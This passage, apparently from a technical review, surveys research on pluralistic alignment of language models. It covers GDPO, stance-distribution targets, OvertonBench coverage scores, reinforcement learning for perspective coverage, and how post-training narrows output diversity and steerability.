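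### Choosing a belief before answering

A single policy can also express a range of views if it first picks one and then defends it. This is the idea of group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, developed. They call the view a belief, $b$, meaning how far someone agrees with a position, and split the policy into two parts:

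$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,b)$$

The loss has two parts. The first trains the policy to express each belief as often as it occurs in the group, mainly by penalizing the KL divergence between the policy's distribution of beliefs and the group's. The second is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt.

In ordinary DPO, the critical answer is preferred in one record and the favorable answer in another, so the two records push the policy in opposite directions and it learns the more common preference. With the belief in the prompt, the policy can learn both. When Yao and colleagues trained with DPO, the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers grew for majority views, but for minority views it was negative and became more negative. With GDPO, the gap grew for both.

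The questions and answer frequencies for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, and GPT-3.5 turned them into dialogues. The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the policy's beliefs and the country's survey answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Consistency is the share of answers that contain the stated belief, as labeled by GPT-4o.

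| Country | Distance: imitation | Distance: DPO | Distance: GDPO | Consistency: imitation | Consistency: DPO | Consistency: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 44% | 39% | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 44% | 47% | 59% |

GDPO comes closest to the survey, and plain imitation of the preferred answers is second. DPO starts from the imitation model and nearly triples its distance from the survey. This agrees with PLURAL, where DPO lost more of the differences between countries than imitation did. When Yao and colleagues trained with each part of GDPO's loss alone, only the first part brought the beliefs closer to the survey.

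The consistency figures are a problem because the distance depends on the beliefs that the policy states before it answers, and over 40% of GDPO's answers don't contain the stated belief. A user who reads only the answers could therefore see a quite different mix of views, which Yao and colleagues didn't measure.

The paper also includes an answer in which the GDPO policy condemns the European Union's climate policy, a view with an 8% share in the data. A single answer is weak evidence, since a policy that matched the data would express this view about 8% of the time.

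GDPO gave similar results on real movie reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and the target was the distribution of Amazon users' ratings. It had the lowest distance and the highest consistency of the three methods. GDPO mainly requires a separate model for each group and data with stated beliefs. PLURAL's survey answers would meet the second requirement, but most preference datasets wouldn't.

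### Setting a target for the mix of views

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, keep the usual reinforcement learning objective and add a penalty for straying from a chosen mix of views. Let $p_\pi(s\mid x)$ be the share of the policy's answers that express view $s$, and let $q(s\mid x)$ be the developer's target. The objective for each prompt is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

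where $\kappa$ is the weight of the new penalty. If $p_{\text{RL}}$ is the mix that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce, the best policy's mix is

$$p(s\mid x) \propto p_{\text{RL}}(s\mid x)^{1-a}\,q(s\mid x)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\kappa}{\beta+\kappa}$$

A pooled reward model that learned a 60/40 preference between A and B led to a policy that gave A about 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. With a 60/40 target, setting $\kappa$ to 0.1 lowers this to 90% and setting it to 0.9 lowers it to 68%, so the penalty has to be strong to undo the collapse.

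Among answers that express the same view, relative probabilities are exactly what ordinary reinforcement learning would produce. Training can still favor a clear defense of current car access over a muddled one, while the target controls how often the policy defends that position. This is an advantage over preference matching, which spreads probability over individual answers and, in its pure form, produced gibberish.

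To identify the view each answer expresses, stance-distribution matching uses one AI judge to pick out the prompts that raise a given issue and another to place the policy's answers on a scale between two opposing positions. Estimating the mix of views for every prompt would take many answers per prompt, so the method combines the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares the overall mix with the target. In two preliminary tests with a Llama 3 8B model, it raised the reward for one cultural value while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target.

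### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

When prompts are combined in this way, a policy could reach a 50/50 total by always supporting restrictions on cars in half of the relevant prompts and always opposing them in the other half. Everyone who asked about car-free streets would then get the same position. Dierking and colleagues consider a target across prompts more natural, though, because users don't usually ask the same question repeatedly.

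Totals can also hide errors about groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equally large groups with opposite preferences, a model that ignores the groups matches the total just as well as the one that reverses them:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Error for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Model that ignores the group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model that reverses the groups | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

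The overprediction for one group cancels the underprediction for the other. In general, if $w_g$ is the size of group $g$, the total is $\sum_g w_g P(y\mid x,g)$, and many combinations of group distributions give the same total. A policy that isn't told who is asking can do no better than the middle row. The reversed model is worse than having no group information, since a system that uses it to tailor answers will usually give each group the answer the other group prefers.

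GDPO's results are limited because a policy could match Pakistan's survey answers overall and still swap the views of its older and younger citizens. Measuring each group separately would check for this, but the target shares are uncertain for small groups. A share of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 respondents and 16 points with 25.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

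Viewpoint coverage concerns a single answer, so it needs a different test. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people representative of the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 contested questions and, for each one, wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight language models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

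The resulting benchmark, OvertonBench, scores a model by the average share of viewpoints that its answers cover. The eight models, from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and a typical answer covered a little over two. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covers it raises the score to only 0.687.

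Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who hold them raises the average to 0.48, still below the 0.524 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, so an answer that agrees with the majority's position can still miss the threshold. The score therefore measures whether people feel represented, which depends on an answer's wording as well as the positions it mentions.

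Models with higher coverage also tended to seem more politically slanted to raters in another study. The correlation was −0.41, but with seven models, unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly about a third of the time. Still, an answer could plausibly seem neutral by expressing few views that anyone holds.

Information about the user can also reduce coverage. In tests based on real online discussions, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the crowd's views when given the user's beliefs. A persona that improves steerability may therefore narrow the range of views in an answer.

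### Rewarding one answer for several viewpoints

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train directly for coverage of perspectives in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their data contain about 31,000 situations, most with at least five different perspectives. A language model wrote these perspectives and people then reviewed them, although the paper describes them as human perspectives.

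The policy learns to list its perspectives and then summarize them in ordinary prose. The reward for each answer has two main parts:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{reference perspectives}}, \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{perspectives listed}}$$

A model trained to compare sentences by meaning identifies matches between the listed perspectives and the references. Each perspective can match only one reference, and the two must be each other's closest remaining option. Without this rule, several similar sentences could match the same reference. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the trained policy's coverage score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

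Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. For example, a prompt about car-free streets might have five reference perspectives. An answer lists six perspectives, three of which match different references and two of which repeat each other. It covers 3/5 of the references, which earns 1.2 points, and 5/6 of its perspectives are distinct, which earns 0.2. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

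Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, because each additional perspective was another chance to match a reference. The extra length brought no benefit. On situations with five references, removing the reward changed the coverage score from 54.6 to 53.9 and uniqueness from 97.7% to 91.4%. But when Fu and colleagues gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the coverage score fell to 43.7.

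Neither reward penalizes a perspective that nobody holds. A seventh perspective in the example, calling for a ban on all private cars, would leave coverage unchanged and slightly raise uniqueness. The rewards therefore lack the validity measure that Wu and Bodhwani pair with coverage.

The table compares trained policies, which received no instruction to be pluralistic, with models that were told to cover several perspectives. The first score, from 0 to 100, is an automatic classifier's rating of how strongly the reference perspectives appear in the answer. The second comes from a version of OvertonBench adapted to use an AI judge instead of human ratings, so it isn't comparable with the human scores above.

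| Policy | Coverage on the authors' test set | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained policies easily beat GPT-5.4 on their own test set, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on viewpoints from real people, where the 3B policy's improvement over instructions was also much smaller. The policies' lead on their own test set probably comes partly from learning the style and typical content of the reference perspectives. The result on real people's viewpoints is more relevant to users, and it still shows that training can make an 8B model about as pluralistic as a far larger model with explicit instructions.

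### What post-training does to the range of views

OvertonBench tested only finished models, so it can't show what preference training changed. For that, researchers compare a base model with later versions of the same model. An early comparison, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024), found that one kind of pluralism can increase while another decreases. It used 434 contested yes-or-no questions to test the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answers varied between attempts. The chat version more often presented both sides and did so consistently. Most of the information it left out was unhelpful, according to GPT-4.

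The spread of views across answers fell, while coverage within an answer rose. The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long, which gave them more room for a second view. But an answer that gives "both sides" covers only two positions, and the questions in OvertonBench typically had about six.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through each stage of training. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

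| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The Think version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM's value-laden questions. Little of this loss came from preference training, because the imitation stage, which used answers from only two teacher models, had already removed most of the variety. Turning off the model's reasoning didn't restore it. This fits the GDPO experiments, where imitation kept much of the spread of views because the examples contained it.

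This measure doesn't show whether viewpoints disappeared, because a policy that listed six positions in every reply would have low diversity but excellent coverage. On PRISM, the Think version's answers still contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing different positions or was incoherent.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared people's choices with those of 25 models and found that when people were divided, every model was far more one-sided. Different models also tended to pick the same side, so using several of them wouldn't restore the missing views. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) sorted proposed climate solutions into 48 topics and compared each topic's prominence in the base and post-trained versions of eight model families. They report that a model specialized in climate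 questions helped preserve a broader range of solutions.

Post-training can weaken steerability as well. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from one source, such as a single person's survey answers, and tested how well they predicted the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with base models and raised it in 7. It also made the models overconfident. On the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning, but the probability the model typically gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%.

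Spectrum Tuning, the proposed remedy, trains a base model on many such series of examples from over 40 data sources, so that it learns to spread its probability over the plausible answers and adjust as it sees more examples. On the same survey, it raised the typical probability the model gave to the actual answer to about 26%. Across held-out tasks, it mostly matched the base model's accuracy and sometimes improved on it. The method is promising for predicting a population's answers, but the tests provide less evidence about how well the model works as an assistant.

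Dierking and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that one-sided training makes models less steerable. They trained models to favor one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning all made the favored side dominant by default and made the models worse at arguing for the other side on request, including on topics absent from the training data. This decline was larger with a weaker KL penalty.

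Dierking and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 models that had become almost impossible to steer and had largely stopped recognizing which answer matched the other side's values. They briefly trained the models to identify which answer expressed which value. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their default position. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so part of the recovery may come from that similarity.
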